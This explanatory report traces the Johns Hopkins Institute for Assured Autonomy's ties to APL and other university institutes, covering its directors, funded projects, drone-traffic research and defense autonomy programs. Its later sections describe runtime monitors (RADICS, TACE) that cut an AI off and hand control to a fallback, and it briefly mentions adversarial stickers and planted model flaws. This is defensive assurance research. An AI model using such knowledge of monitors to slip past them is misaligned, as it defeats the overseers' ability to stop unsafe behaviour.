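# How the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy relates to the Applied Physics Laboratory and the university's other AI institutes

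## The four Johns Hopkins bodies and the kinds of tie between them

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (IAA) is a research institute at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland. It studies the safety of machines and software that act without a person steering them, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and some medical systems. The Whiting School of Engineering in Baltimore runs it jointly with the university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large defense and space laboratory in Laurel. The university also has an older institute for computer security, the Information Security Institute (ISI), and a newer one for artificial intelligence in general, the Data Science and AI Institute (DSAI). All four work on overlapping subjects. Whether they form a single organization depends on which of leadership, money, research and people they share.

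### The four bodies

APL is by far the oldest of the four. It dates from March 10, 1942, according to SAE International's *Facility Focus*, and began as part of the federal effort to turn American science to the war. The US government is still its main customer. APL's *2023 Annual Report* put revenue for the fiscal year at $2.33 billion, from 152 government sponsors. The Navy supplied 27% and NASA 21%; defense offices, including the Navy, supplied 68% in total. APL had more than 8,700 staff that year. It is both a research division of the university and a limited liability company with its own Board of Managers. In 2023 the board included the university's president, the chair of the university's trustees and several retired admirals.

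ISI came almost sixty years later. In December 2000, Nextgov's *Research center opening for info security* reported that the center planned to hold its first seminars the following spring and offer a wider range of courses by September 2001. Its researchers would study the security of electronic transactions, the privacy of medical databases and attacks by computer criminals, and government officials could turn to it for guidance and trained graduates. Teaching has remained central to ISI. *JHU Information Security Institute*, its entry in the Maryland Tech Council's business directory, describes it as the university's focal point for research and education in information security, assurance and privacy. A federal award abstract on the grants database Grantome places its master's program in the Whiting School and shows that the National Science Foundation has funded scholarships there.

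The IAA's founding date is less certain. The university committed $30 million to establish it in 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021), and its first research projects started early that year. But Donaldson's *Dr. Cara LaPointe*, an interview with one of the institute's first two directors, dates an IAA partnership with AUVSI, a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, to 2019. The name was most likely in use before the money arrived. The better founding date seems to be 2020, because the institute could pay for research from then. Johns Hopkins University's *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor* (2020), an October 2020 job advertisement, names the university, the Whiting School and APL as the founders.

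The IAA's work is meant for government, industry and the public. In March 2024 Johns Hopkins APL reported that the IAA was leading the university's part in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the Commerce Department had set up to develop AI safety standards. According to the same announcement, APL and the Whiting School still ran the IAA jointly.

DSAI is the newest of the four. The university's president, Ron Daniels, announced plans for it in 2023, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. Fortune's August 2023 coverage of the launch described an institute for "data science and translation", and The Daily Record's *New Johns Hopkins institute aims to make Baltimore an AI hub* (2024) still called it a "planned" Data Science and Translation Institute that January, so a search for early records of DSAI needs both names. The Baltimore Banner reported that the institute would centralize AI and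 data projects already under way around the university, be based on the Homewood campus in Baltimore, and receive money from an anonymous donor.

DSAI's place in the university differs from the IAA's. A Johns Hopkins fellowship advertisement with a January 2026 closing date lists the school as "Academic Centers", although one might have expected the Whiting School. A label in a hiring system is weak evidence of who governs the institute, but it is consistent with the president having announced DSAI.

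| Body | Founding date | Parent | Main sponsors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APL | March 10, 1942 | Johns Hopkins University, as a research division | Navy, NASA and other federal agencies | Research and engineering for the US government |
| ISI | Reported December 2000; first seminars planned for spring 2001 | Johns Hopkins University; master's program in the Whiting School | National Science Foundation, for scholarships | Research and teaching in information security |
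| IAA | 2020; name in use by 2019 | APL and the Whiting School, jointly | The university | Safe and trustworthy autonomous systems |
| DSAI | Announced 2023 | Johns Hopkins University | The university and an anonymous donor | Data science and AI across all fields |

The dates for APL and the IAA agree with official pages. The Defense Department also gives 1942 for the laboratory, and APL reported the 2020 commitment. ISI's date comes from a news report published at the time.

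### Why APL is not like a campus department

APL is a university-affiliated research center (UARC), a legal and contractual status that explains most of the differences between it and the other three bodies. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* page dates the formal category to 1996, although some of the relationships behind it go back to the Second World War. The page lists the Navy as APL's primary sponsor.

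The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) defines a UARC as a research organization within a university that maintains an engineering or research capability the department considers essential. A UARC has a long-term relationship with the department and receives, on average, more than $6 million a year in sole-source contracts, which are awarded without competition. The threshold stayed at $2 million for centers established before fiscal year 2010. The primary sponsor oversees the arrangement and reviews it roughly every five years, but other agencies may also give the center work.

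In exchange, the center generally may not bid against companies for development or production work that draws on expertise it built with sole-source money. If it makes its capabilities available to one company, it has to make them equally available to all potential industrial partners. These restrictions don't apply to a professor in an ordinary department, who competes for grants.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development* puts federal research commitments to APL at $1.29 billion in fiscal year 2024, about 59% of the total for all UARCs. The Defense Department accounted for $834 million of APL's total and NASA for $424 million.

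The same arrangement also leads to secrecy. The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013) explains that because a UARC must stay free of conflicts of interest, the government can show it sensitive data that an ordinary contractor would not see, including companies' proprietary data. Some of APL's work is also classified. Johns Hopkins APL's *University Collaborations*, a 2025 account, mentions that participants in a space strategy forum visited the laboratory for sessions on "often classified" topics and facilities. Security requirements can also apply to people on campus. The 2020 advertisement for the IAA's executive director required a security clearance investigation and US citizenship, even though the director was to be a Whiting School employee. The advertisement gave no reason, but the obvious explanation is that the post also carried an appointment at APL.

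APL staff and university faculty also do different work. APL's scientists, engineers and analysts carry out tasks that sponsors define and pay for. According to the 2013 guide, UARC staff may also help an agency draft contract terms or judge the technical merits of bids, under government supervision. University faculty mostly choose their own problems, publish the results and teach.

APL is a division of Johns Hopkins and can enter into a joint institute with the engineering school, even though the Navy is its primary sponsor. The 2013 guide describes UARCs as "answerable only to their DoD customers", but that phrase concerns the independence of their technical advice. The 2010 plan expressly leaves the authority of university trustees and other governing bodies intact.

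### What "assured autonomy" means

The IAA's founders set out their idea of the field in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021), an article in APL's technical journal. They call a system autonomous if it acts without human intervention, and "assured", or trustworthy, if someone can vouch that it is always safe, secure, ethical and reliable, and that it does what it is supposed to do. They thought nobody could yet vouch for that. No finite amount of testing could meet the "always" if taken literally, but the research they describe is more modest. It aims to develop tools and methods for building assurance into a system's design, development, operation and protection.

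The authors break the goal into four requirements. A system should be safe and reliable in the unconstrained world, secure against attack, predictable among people and other machines, and ethical in its effects on society.

One of the article's examples helps to distinguish security from reliability. Someone can make small, innocent-looking changes to a stop sign so that a car's vision software misreads it, which is a security problem. If the software misreads a stop sign because snow covers half of it, that is a reliability problem. The car may run through the junction in both cases. Snow covers signs at random, so engineers can estimate how often the software will fail by testing it on thousands of signs in all weathers. An attacker, however, looks for a pattern of stickers that fools the software and then uses it on purpose. Software that reads 9,999 out of 10,000 ordinary signs correctly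 could still fail every time it meets that pattern. Evidence about reliability is therefore poor evidence about security, and vice versa.

The institute sorts its work into three "pillars", which leaders of the university and APL planned before the executive director's job was advertised. Technology covers the first two requirements, including the snow and sticker examples. Ecosystem covers how autonomous systems interact with each other, older equipment and people; one early project was a prototype traffic management system for low-flying drones. Policy and governance covers law, ethics and public trust; one project used simulation to test proposed policies for self-driving cars.

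These divisions are loose. The 2020 advertisement lists fairness under ecosystem, while a year later LaPointe and colleagues put a project on fairness in health care and automotive AI under policy and governance. They acknowledge that solutions may fall under more than one division. The scheme's breadth matters more than its divisions for how the IAA relates to its neighbors. Security is ISI's whole subject and machine learning is central to DSAI's, so the IAA's program was bound to overlap with both, whether or not anyone arranged for them to cooperate.

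### Four kinds of tie

Institutions can work on the same subject without being connected. Four kinds of connection are worth testing for, and each requires different evidence.

Two bodies share governance when they hold authority over the same organization and can choose its head, set its budget or change its purpose. APL and the Whiting School share governance of the IAA. Belonging to the same university doesn't count, because then every department at Johns Hopkins would share governance with every other. The university president's seat on APL's board doesn't count either, because it connects APL to the university as a whole and not to DSAI or ISI in particular.

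A funding tie exists when one body pays for another's work, or when both pay into a common program. Joint projects are research that people from two bodies carry out together. The two often occur together, as in the SURPASS program. Johns Hopkins APL's *SURPASS Projects Tackle the ‘Beyond Possible’* describes it as a joint effort of APL and the Whiting School that provides up to $3.75 million for research teams. Each team has one leader from the laboratory and one from the school. In the third round, 31 teams applied and three won, with 18 months to do their research. SURPASS brings the IAA's two parents together but is not an IAA program, so a project that pairs an APL engineer with a Whiting School professor is not necessarily the IAA's work.

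The fourth kind of tie is the shared appointment, where one person holds posts in two bodies. In 2021, for instance, Anton Dahbura was both co-director of the IAA and executive director of ISI. This can matter a good deal because the same person hears about both institutes' plans, but it gives neither institute authority over the other.

These kinds of tie are easy to confuse. Suppose a computer science professor wins a two-year grant from one institute and spends it on a project with an engineer at APL. Three years after the grant ends, the university makes the professor director of a second institute. A short biography would mention both institutes, and a reader might think they were closely linked. But the first institute's money went to the professor's research, not to the second institute, and the joint project was with APL. The professor held no post at the first institute, and the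 grant ended before the directorship began. Neither institute has authority over the other. They are connected only through one person's career. That might well make later cooperation easier, but an institutional tie would require a new agreement, a common budget or a new project.

If the professor had stayed on as research director of the first institute while running the second, the two institutes would have had a shared appointment for as long as both posts lasted. Because such ties can end, dates matter, especially when most of the evidence comes from press releases. Universities announce new partnerships but rarely announce that one has lapsed. APL's March 2024 description of the IAA is good evidence for that month but weaker evidence for later years.

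A lack of public evidence for a tie is even harder to interpret. Two campus institutes that ran a large program together would probably advertise it, so finding no mention of one is weak evidence that none exists. It is weaker evidence in APL's case, because some of the laboratory's work is classified and a joint project there could leave no public trace.

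## How the engineering school and APL run the IAA together

APL and the Whiting School run the IAA, but LaPointe and colleagues describe the $30 million committed in 2020 to start it as an internal investment from the office of the university's president. With that money, the institute could choose its research topics before looking for outside partners, whereas APL mostly depends on tasks from sponsors.

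The 2020 job advertisement and 2021 announcements don't mention a governing board or a way to settle disagreements between the engineering school and APL. The best public evidence of how they share control is therefore who holds the senior posts and who employs them.

### The directors

At first, APL staff held two of the IAA's three senior posts. The co-directors were Cara LaPointe of APL, who also managed its Assured Intelligent Systems program, and Anton Dahbura of the Whiting School, who also headed ISI. The research director, David Silberberg, was an assistant program manager at APL and led the selection of the first projects, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

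The co-directors were preparing for an executive director, a job that Johns Hopkins University advertised in October 2020. The Whiting School would employ the director, who would hold appointments at both the school and APL. Candidates needed the record of a tenured full professor, and the job included some teaching. The post was also a Bloomberg Distinguished Professorship, and the university appoints those professors in at least two departments, divisions or centers. Because the shared appointment was part of the job, a successor on the same terms would have one too.

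James Bellingham was named the IAA's executive director in May 2021. He came from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and had spent more than 30 years developing small robotic submarines. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, he would also be a research professor in the Whiting School's mechanical engineering department and a senior advisor in APL's Asymmetric Operations Sector, helping to advance government and defense innovations for national security. LaPointe and Dahbura stayed on as directors. Bellingham received a Bloomberg professorship in "exploration robotics" that November. In Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*, APL's director and the university's provost welcomed him as the institute's leader.

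Neither announcement explains how Bellingham divides time between the posts. "Senior advisor" sounds like a role without authority over APL's staff. The role probably gives Bellingham useful contacts and knowledge of the sector's work, but little control over it.

The school also provided the building. In the summer of 2021, the IAA planned to move into the Whiting School's Stieff Silver complex, a former silver factory in Baltimore.

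Bellingham still seems to be in charge. *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World* (2025), the program for a space exploration workshop on December 8 and 9, 2025, lists Bellingham as a professor and the IAA's executive director. The evidence for the other posts is weaker. In July 2025 the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (2025) referred to "IAA's Anton Dahbura" on the social network Bluesky, without giving a title. USGIF's *Cara LaPointe*, a biography from a geospatial intelligence foundation, calls LaPointe co-director but is undated. Silberberg's title comes from 2021, too long ago to show who directs the institute's research now.

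### The first ten projects

The IAA's first research portfolio consisted of ten two-year projects that shared $6.5 million, an average of $650,000 each, or $325,000 a year. The total was a little over a fifth of the university's $30 million. APL's announcement did not include budgets for individual projects, so some may have received much more than others.

The table lists the lead investigators, with their institutions as LaPointe and colleagues gave them in 2021.

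| Project | Aim | APL | Whiting School, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying Factors to Explain the Behavior of Deep Learning Systems | Explain AI decisions to people | Anna Buczak | Mark Dredze |
| Regression Analysis for Autonomy Performance Comparison | Find new failures in updated software | Paul Stankiewicz | Marin Kobilarov |
| Verified Assured Learning for Unmanned Embedded Systems (VALUES) | Guarantee safe behavior in machines that keep learning | Aurora Schmidt | Greg Hager, Marin Kobilarov |
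| Physical Domain Adversarial Machine Learning | Protect image recognition from patches and obstructions | Philippe Burlina | Yinzhi Cao, Alan Yuille |
| Risk-Sensitive Adversarial Learning | Teach machines to avoid outcomes people consider too risky | Ryan Gardner | Raman Arora |
| Runtime Assurance of Distributed Intelligent Control Systems (RADICS) | Keep AI traffic control safe | Tamim Sookoor | Yair Amir |
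| Assuring Autonomous Airspace Operations | Manage low-flying drones | Lanier Watkins | Louis Whitcomb |
| Assured Autonomous Vehicle Policy | Test policies for self-driving cars | Joshua Mueller | Tak Igusa; Johnathon Ehsani and Jeff Michael (Bloomberg School of Public Health) |
| Fairness and Privacy Attacks in AI | Make medical and automotive AI fairer and more private | Philippe Burlina | Yinzhi Cao |
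| Socially Aware Robot Navigation | Teach robots to move politely among people | I-Jeng Wang | Chien-Ming Huang |

Each of the ten projects had exactly one leader from APL and at least one from the Whiting School. The IAA had invited proposals from across Johns Hopkins, and an open competition is unlikely to have produced this pattern by chance. The institute probably required mixed teams or strongly favored them, although the 2021 announcement includes no such rule. Burlina, Kobilarov and Cao each led two projects, so 21 people filled the 24 leadership positions.

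Some of the subjects suited mixed teams. The self-driving car project paired traffic simulations of a Baltimore community with surveys of public opinion, so public health researchers joined the engineers. VALUES combined physical models of a vehicle, neural networks that keep learning, and mathematical methods for proving that a system stays within safe limits. Its researchers planned to check the results on a testbed for unmanned vehicles.

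Other projects dealt with narrower problems. Software updates often fix one fault and introduce another, so Stankiewicz and Kobilarov used statistics to compare two versions of the same autonomous system and find the conditions in which the newer one might fail. Arora and Gardner worked on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. A machine that only maximizes its average reward may learn behavior that brings small everyday gains but, on rare occasions, causes a disaster. That would be unacceptable in a surgical robot, one of the project's intended uses.

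The list is strong evidence that the IAA paid for joint projects between 2020 and 2022. It doesn't show that the institute brought these people together, since some may have been collaborating already. It also doesn't show how closely they worked. Two leaders might have built one system together, or they might have divided the money and met twice a year. The projects the institute chose in 2020 are also poor evidence of what it was funding five years later.

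### Managing drone traffic

Assuring Autonomous Airspace Operations paired Watkins, a cybersecurity researcher at APL, with Whitcomb, a robotics professor at the Whiting School. They studied crowding below 400 feet, where small drones fly. In *Clearing the Skies*, Magill (2023) reports that experts predict 65,000 drone takeoffs and landings an hour by 2035, while the busiest US airports can handle only 300 commercial flights an hour. The comparison is loose, because the drones won't all use one airport. But the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) proposed system relies heavily on people controlling the drones, and Watkins thought it could not handle that much traffic.

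The researchers studied a system with three layers of protection. Before takeoff, software plans a route clear of other flights and schedules the flight so that drones can use the same airspace at different times. In the air, each drone has its own software for avoiding moving obstacles. The traffic system also compares the drone's reported position with its planned path to detect any drone that strays.

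The team tested these layers with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with random changes and counting how often things go wrong. They simulated hundreds of thousands of scenarios in three dimensions, included errors in the sensor readings, and tested what happened when "rogue" drones entered the airspace. They used near misses between drones as one measure of safety.

Watkins, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Roles of Autonomy and Assurance in the Future of Uncrewed Aircraft* that both advance planning and collision avoidance reduced collisions and counteracted the effects of rogue drones. The added safety may slow flights, though, since earlier studies the team built on had found that autonomous systems could delay their completion.

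The traffic software could make mistakes, so the researchers also built a monitor to check it, which Watkins compared to someone looking over the algorithm's shoulder. *Assuring Autonomous UAS Traffic Management Systems Using Explainable, Fuzzy Logic, Black Box Monitoring* (Hamilton, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor based on fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. If two drones are 40 meters apart, a simple rule has to class that distance as either safe or dangerous, while a fuzzy rule can treat the drones as 70% "close" and combine that with how fast the gap is shrinking to estimate a degree of risk. A "black box" monitor evaluates software from its inputs and outputs, so it can check a company's product without access to the code.

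All this evidence comes from simulation. Watkins told Magill that the algorithms "worked marvelously", but only in the scenarios the team had examined, and the 2023 paper warned that some algorithms might fail in unknown ways. The paper also concluded that replacing human control with autonomy is probably the best way to keep crowded airspace safe. That conclusion seems to rest mainly on the traffic forecast, since Magill mentions no test of the software against human controllers.

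The IAA deserves only part of the credit for this research, because its funding extended an existing line of APL work and added a partner from the school. APL said in August 2021 that the institute had funded the initial work, but called the project an offshoot of the laboratory's decades-long collaboration with the FAA. Watkins also saw military uses for it, such as managing drone swarms over a battlefield or telling friend from foe in a battle between ships, submarine vehicles and aircraft.

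Whitcomb is not among the six authors APL named for the project's June 2021 conference paper or the seven listed on the fuzzy logic paper that August, but is a co-author of the 2023 article. The author lists suggest that Watkins's APL colleagues did most of the early work, though Whitcomb may have advised or supervised from the start without being listed. The 2023 article appeared more than a year after the two-year grant was due to end, so the collaboration, or at least the writing, continued past that date.

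### The Challenge Grants

By early 2025 the IAA was supporting research through Challenge Grants. It wrote that May that the teams had tackled "existential challenges" in assurance and autonomy. Its posts don't give the size of the grants, the number of teams, or whether the money came from the original $30 million, so they don't show whether the institute's research budget had grown or shrunk since 2020.

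Ariel Greenberg and Chien-Ming Huang led one of the teams, which investigated the concepts and technology a machine would need to act with prosocial intent, that is, to act in order to help others. The institute also described the subject as "ethical intervention policies", or rules about when a machine should step in. For example, a hospital delivery robot might come across a patient struggling to stand. It would have to recognize that its delivery instructions don't cover the situation, then decide whether to help, call a nurse or stay out of the way.

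Huang had also led the project on polite robots in the first portfolio, so at least one researcher from the school received IAA support in both periods. The earlier project studied how a robot should avoid bothering people, while the later one studied when it should help them. The institute didn't give Greenberg's employer, so its posts alone don't establish that the later project also paired the school with APL.

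The institute still presented itself as a joint effort. Its Bluesky profile, which had new posts until at least November 2025, describes its work as Johns Hopkins research and APL development. Most of the events it advertised that year were academic, such as seminars in university buildings, short talks by graduate students and a lecture series with the university's Berman Institute of Bioethics. APL is less visible there, perhaps because a public feed suits seminar announcements better than discussion of work for defense sponsors.

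### Other bridges between the school and the laboratory

The Whiting School and APL also work together without the IAA. Their largest alternative may be SURPASS, a joint grant program they launched in 2022. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Connection*, the first round gave four projects a total of more than $3.7 million over 18 months. That averages about $925,000 per project, nearly twice as much per month as an average project in the IAA's first portfolio. Johns Hopkins APL's *SURPASS Cohort Poised to Create Transformative Technologies* (2024) announced four more projects, including glasses meant to restore sight to people with incurable vision loss.

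The three SURPASS winners that APL announced in August 2026 brought the total to eleven. The three new projects address the shortage of organs for transplant, new ways to harvest hydrogen, and flight in very low Earth orbit. None is mainly about whether people can trust an autonomous machine, so SURPASS doesn't seem to compete with the IAA for the same research.

Johns Hopkins APL's *Hopkins Collaboration Expands Access to Maritime Testing and Advanced Sensing* (October 2026) reported that Whiting School students had also worked with APL researchers to make testing at sea and optical sensors cheaper and easier to use. The students did this work, which has national security applications, for their final-year mechanical engineering design course.

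People can also hold appointments at both APL and the university without the IAA. APL supports Engineering for Professionals, the school's part-time and online graduate programs, and some APL staff run them. Watkins has chaired the programs in computer science and cybersecurity. In February 2026 Johns Hopkins APL (2026) reported that Stephanie Caporaletti, a supervisor in the Asymmetric Operations Sector, had become chair of engineering management. The program for the December 2025 space workshop lists Robert Braun as both head of APL's Space Sector and a professor of mechanical engineering at the university. The workshop had organizers from APL, the medical school and the computer science department, and it received money from the Nexus Awards, a separate university program.

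These arrangements could continue if the IAA closed. Unlike them, the IAA is a standing organization for one field of research, and its director's job description includes finding new ways for the school and the laboratory to collaborate.

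## APL's defense autonomy work and where it overlaps with the IAA

The IAA's main point of contact inside APL is the Intelligent Systems Center (ISC). APL established the center in 2015 to speed up research in artificial intelligence, robotics and applied neuroscience, according to its *APL Artificial Intelligence Technology Roadmap* (2020). The ISC hosts major projects in those fields and looks after the laboratory's AI strategy, as APL's *Intelligent Systems Center* explains. Because the ISC also works on military systems, it is the most likely place for the IAA's work to overlap with APL's defense research.

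### ISC's role in the IAA

Johns Hopkins APL gave the clearest statement of ISC's authority in March 2024, when it wrote that the center "oversees APL's IAA activities". This covers the laboratory's share of the institute, so an APL engineer on an IAA project presumably answers to ISC for that work. It doesn't give ISC authority over Whiting School professors, including those who co-lead IAA projects, or over the executive director, whom the school employs.

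In a caption in its 2023 annual report, Johns Hopkins APL went further and wrote that ISC "houses" the IAA. APL was probably using the word loosely, because the same caption places the university's planned data science and AI institute at ISC too, although both institutes had plans for homes in Baltimore.

ISC's work on trustworthy AI also involves "close collaboration" with IAA researchers, according to the APL page *Robust and Resilient Artificial Intelligence*. Their subjects are close. ISC studies how to find hidden flaws that an attacker has planted in a model, and how to make machine-learning systems weigh risks. The IAA's project on risk-sensitive learning was meant for surgical robots, whereas ISC wants machines that can rank competing goals on a mission, but much of the mathematics could serve both purposes. The page is undated and doesn't name a joint project, a budget or a person,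 so it is evidence that the two cooperate but doesn't show how much.

The IAA is one of several places where APL staff study assurance. APL's 2020 roadmap defines an intelligent system as one that can perceive, decide, act and work with others, all "at the required level of trust". People should have neither too much nor too little confidence in it. Johns Hopkins APL's *Frontier Intelligent Systems* describes the lab's research program on advanced AI, which includes work on what new systems can't do and how attackers might exploit them.

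### LaPointe's two posts

Cara LaPointe, one of the IAA's first two directors, managed an APL program at the same time. According to UST Media, she began both jobs in January 2019, a year before the university's founding investment. She had previously held senior Navy posts, including chief of staff to the official responsible for unmanned systems.

UST Media calls the APL program Intelligent Autonomous Systems, while other accounts call it Assured Intelligent Systems. APL may have renamed the program, or one of the names may be wrong. Either way, the person who helped run the IAA also managed APL research on a closely related subject. This shared appointment doesn't show that the program paid for IAA projects or took part in them.

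It may also have ended. The 2023 annual report names Bellingham, Dahbura and Silberberg as the IAA's leaders and leaves LaPointe out.

### Three defense programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, sponsored the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, in which AI pilots from eight US teams flew fighter aircraft in simulated combat. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *AlphaDogfight Trials*, APL built the simulation and the algorithms that flew the enemy aircraft, and made the enemy more capable as the teams trained against it. Johns Hopkins APL reported that in the final, held at ISC on August 20, an AI from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

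The trials were part of Air Combat Evolution, a program that aimed to increase trust in autonomous systems for air combat. The program later moved from simulators to real aircraft. APL was on the team that prepared an AI-piloted F-16 to carry the Secretary of the Air Force in May 2024.

Golden Horde is an Air Force program for weapons that communicate and coordinate their attacks. In September 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and APL launched a competition in a virtual "Colosseum" (Sprague, 2021, *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program*). Six companies, a Georgia Tech team and an Air Force team took part. The Air Force planned to hold contests every quarter and have the winners fly their software on real drones in 2022. For its contribution, APL built on the arena it had developed for AlphaDogfight.

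According to Sprague's article, these weapons can operate without direct human control but attack only targets, or groups of targets, that a person selected during mission planning. This partly answers the common objection that a machine might choose whom to kill, but how much it limits the weapons depends on how broadly the planner defines a group. If the group is a single radar station, the weapons mainly decide how to reach it, but if it is every air defense vehicle in a valley, they may also decide which ones to hit. Johns Hopkins APL's *Golden Horde* describes the goal as offensive weapons that learn from their environment and work together to defeat air and missile defenses.

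The third program is meant to keep people out of danger when unexploded ordnance is cleared from large areas such as airfields. Johns Hopkins APL announced in June 2026 that it was working on this with the Army and Navy. APL is adding autonomy to a small robot that bomb disposal teams already use. The robot would navigate on its own, detect explosives from a distance, place a charge or otherwise make the device safe, and continue. ISC roboticists are adapting sensors and computers from earlier Army and Navy projects. APL was still developing and testing the prototype when it made the announcement.

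APL's project pages on AlphaDogfight and Golden Horde, Sprague's article and the 2026 announcement don't mention the IAA. This is unsurprising for Golden Horde, because Precision Strike staff lead APL's part of the work. The omission is a little more informative for the other two, since both involved ISC, which oversees APL's side of the institute. APL could easily have mentioned the IAA if it had contributed. Still, short web pages often leave out partners, and staff may have used methods from IAA research without saying so.

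### RADICS: a supervisor for AI traffic control

The clearest technical overlap is in runtime assurance, which means monitoring an AI system while it runs and handing control to a simpler system when problems arise. RADICS, from the IAA's first portfolio, applies this to traffic lights.

*RADICS*, a 2021 workshop paper by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, describes a traffic-light system with two controllers. One is an AI that usually moves traffic well but may fail in unfamiliar conditions, and the other is a plain timer that is slower but dependable. Both receive the same traffic information and propose what the lights should do next, and a decision module chooses between them.

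Two monitors inform the choice between the AI and the timer. The "black-box" monitor measures how close the traffic is to an unacceptable state. The timer takes over if the traffic gets so close that the timer will soon be unable to restore acceptable conditions. This guards against the worst failures, but only after conditions have deteriorated. The "white-box" monitor is meant to act earlier by estimating how confident the AI is in its decisions. The timer takes over sooner when that confidence is lower.

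The researchers tested this on a simulated two-by-two street grid. They trained the AI for about a week on steady traffic of 500 vehicles an hour at each of eight entrances. The timer took over if the average speed fell below 4 meters per second, or if a forecast showed that it soon would. The AI regained control only if at least a minute had passed and the measured and predicted speeds were both above 5 meters per second. Without the delay, the system might keep switching back and forth, because the timer would clear the jam and the AI would cause it again.

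After about 17 minutes of normal traffic, the researchers cut traffic at seven of the eight entrances to 100 vehicles an hour for five minutes. They already knew the AI handled this badly. Normal traffic then returned for 20 minutes. The table gives average speeds in meters per second.

| Controller | Normal traffic | Unusual traffic | Normal traffic again | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
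| AI only | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| AI with black-box monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| RADICS, with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The AI's traffic slowed by almost half even though there were fewer cars, which should have made the job easier. This made the AI slightly worse than the timer over the whole run. RADICS was about 5% better than the timer, but the timer alone was clearly faster during the unusual period, so RADICS did not eliminate the slowdown caused by the AI's mistake.

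This is a small result from one simulated grid and one kind of surprise, and failure meant congestion, not a crash. The white-box monitor was also simpler than the design suggests. It ran a new traffic simulation every ten seconds to predict the next 100 seconds, and did not look inside the AI.

Wheatman and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that RADICS works only if no single decision can cause total failure, because the safe controller needs time to recover. They think this probably rules out using it in self-driving cars. A bad turn of the steering wheel may leave less than a second to react, compared with minutes for a bad traffic-light decision.

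### TACE: a supervisor for aircraft under test

APL's Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE) supervises autonomous aircraft during test flights. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) explains that this is needed because nobody can script everything an autonomous aircraft will encounter, so there is no way to be sure in advance that it won't leave the test range or fly into another aircraft.

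Before a flight, the test director sets the limits and decides what happens if the aircraft breaks one. During the flight, a "watchdog" program sits between the AI and the autopilot and checks the aircraft's position and movements. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the watchdog cuts off the AI and sends its own commands to the autopilot, such as to fly to a waiting point and circle. The director then decides whether to resume the test, change it or move on. A person can also fly the aircraft over its ordinary radio link. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, engineers ran the watchdog and the AI on separate processors so that a fault in the AI couldn't disable the watchdog.

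TACE can also mix real and simulated objects. In one test at Edwards, two small aircraft searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and alerted the other, which flew over to help and came too close. The watchdog stopped the search and sent the aircraft to separate waiting points. The team ran ten such scenarios, including lost radio links, steep banking and flights across a boundary. Lutz and colleagues report that the tests succeeded, but give no rates for missed violations or false alarms.

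In August 2023 Johns Hopkins APL announced that it was supplying TACE to Autonomy Prime, an Air Force program for testing companies' autonomous aircraft technology quickly and cheaply. Two years later, small businesses tried out navigation systems in the program's test environment, according to DVIDS (2025).

### How RADICS and TACE compare

RADICS and TACE both let the AI work until something goes wrong, then give control to a simpler system that people have more reason to trust. Neither is designed to prove that the AI will always behave well.

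RADICS and TACE differ mainly in what happens after they override the AI. TACE can send the aircraft somewhere safe and wait for a person, because a flight test can stop. RADICS has to keep traffic moving and determine automatically when to return control to the AI, since a city can't suspend its traffic while an engineer investigates. TACE's fallback is therefore easier to build, but it protects only against dangers that the test director thought to include.

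The IAA funded RADICS, while the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center sponsored TACE and its Strategic Capabilities Office later helped to extend it. TACE is older than the IAA. *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016), a patent the university received in 2016, appears to describe an early version. The RADICS researchers built on Simplex, a control design from the 1990s, and their references don't include TACE. The resemblance seems to come from a well-known engineering idea rather than an arrangement between the IAA and the Air Force program.

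RADICS is somewhat more open. Its paper gives the speed thresholds, traffic levels and length of training, so another laboratory could repeat much of the experiment. The TACE paper also explains its design in detail, but the Navy reviewed and approved it before public release. A patent also makes a design public, but it lets the owner control who may use it.

Outsiders can easily confuse APL with the university's campus institutes. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, Thuloweit's Air Force article on flight tests at Edwards, credits TACE to "Johns Hopkins University". This is correct, since APL is part of the university, but a reader might wrongly conclude that a campus institute developed TACE.

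Aurora Schmidt of APL connects the IAA's research with this kind of Air Force work. Schmidt co-led VALUES, the IAA project on machines that keep learning, and co-wrote *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021). The article describes a backup controller that takes over just before a collision, with a mathematical proof that it will avoid one. APL was using the method in an Air Force project to build a watchdog for aircraft tests, which would predict when an aircraft was about to leave the range. The watchdog sounds very much like TACE, but the article doesn't name TACE.

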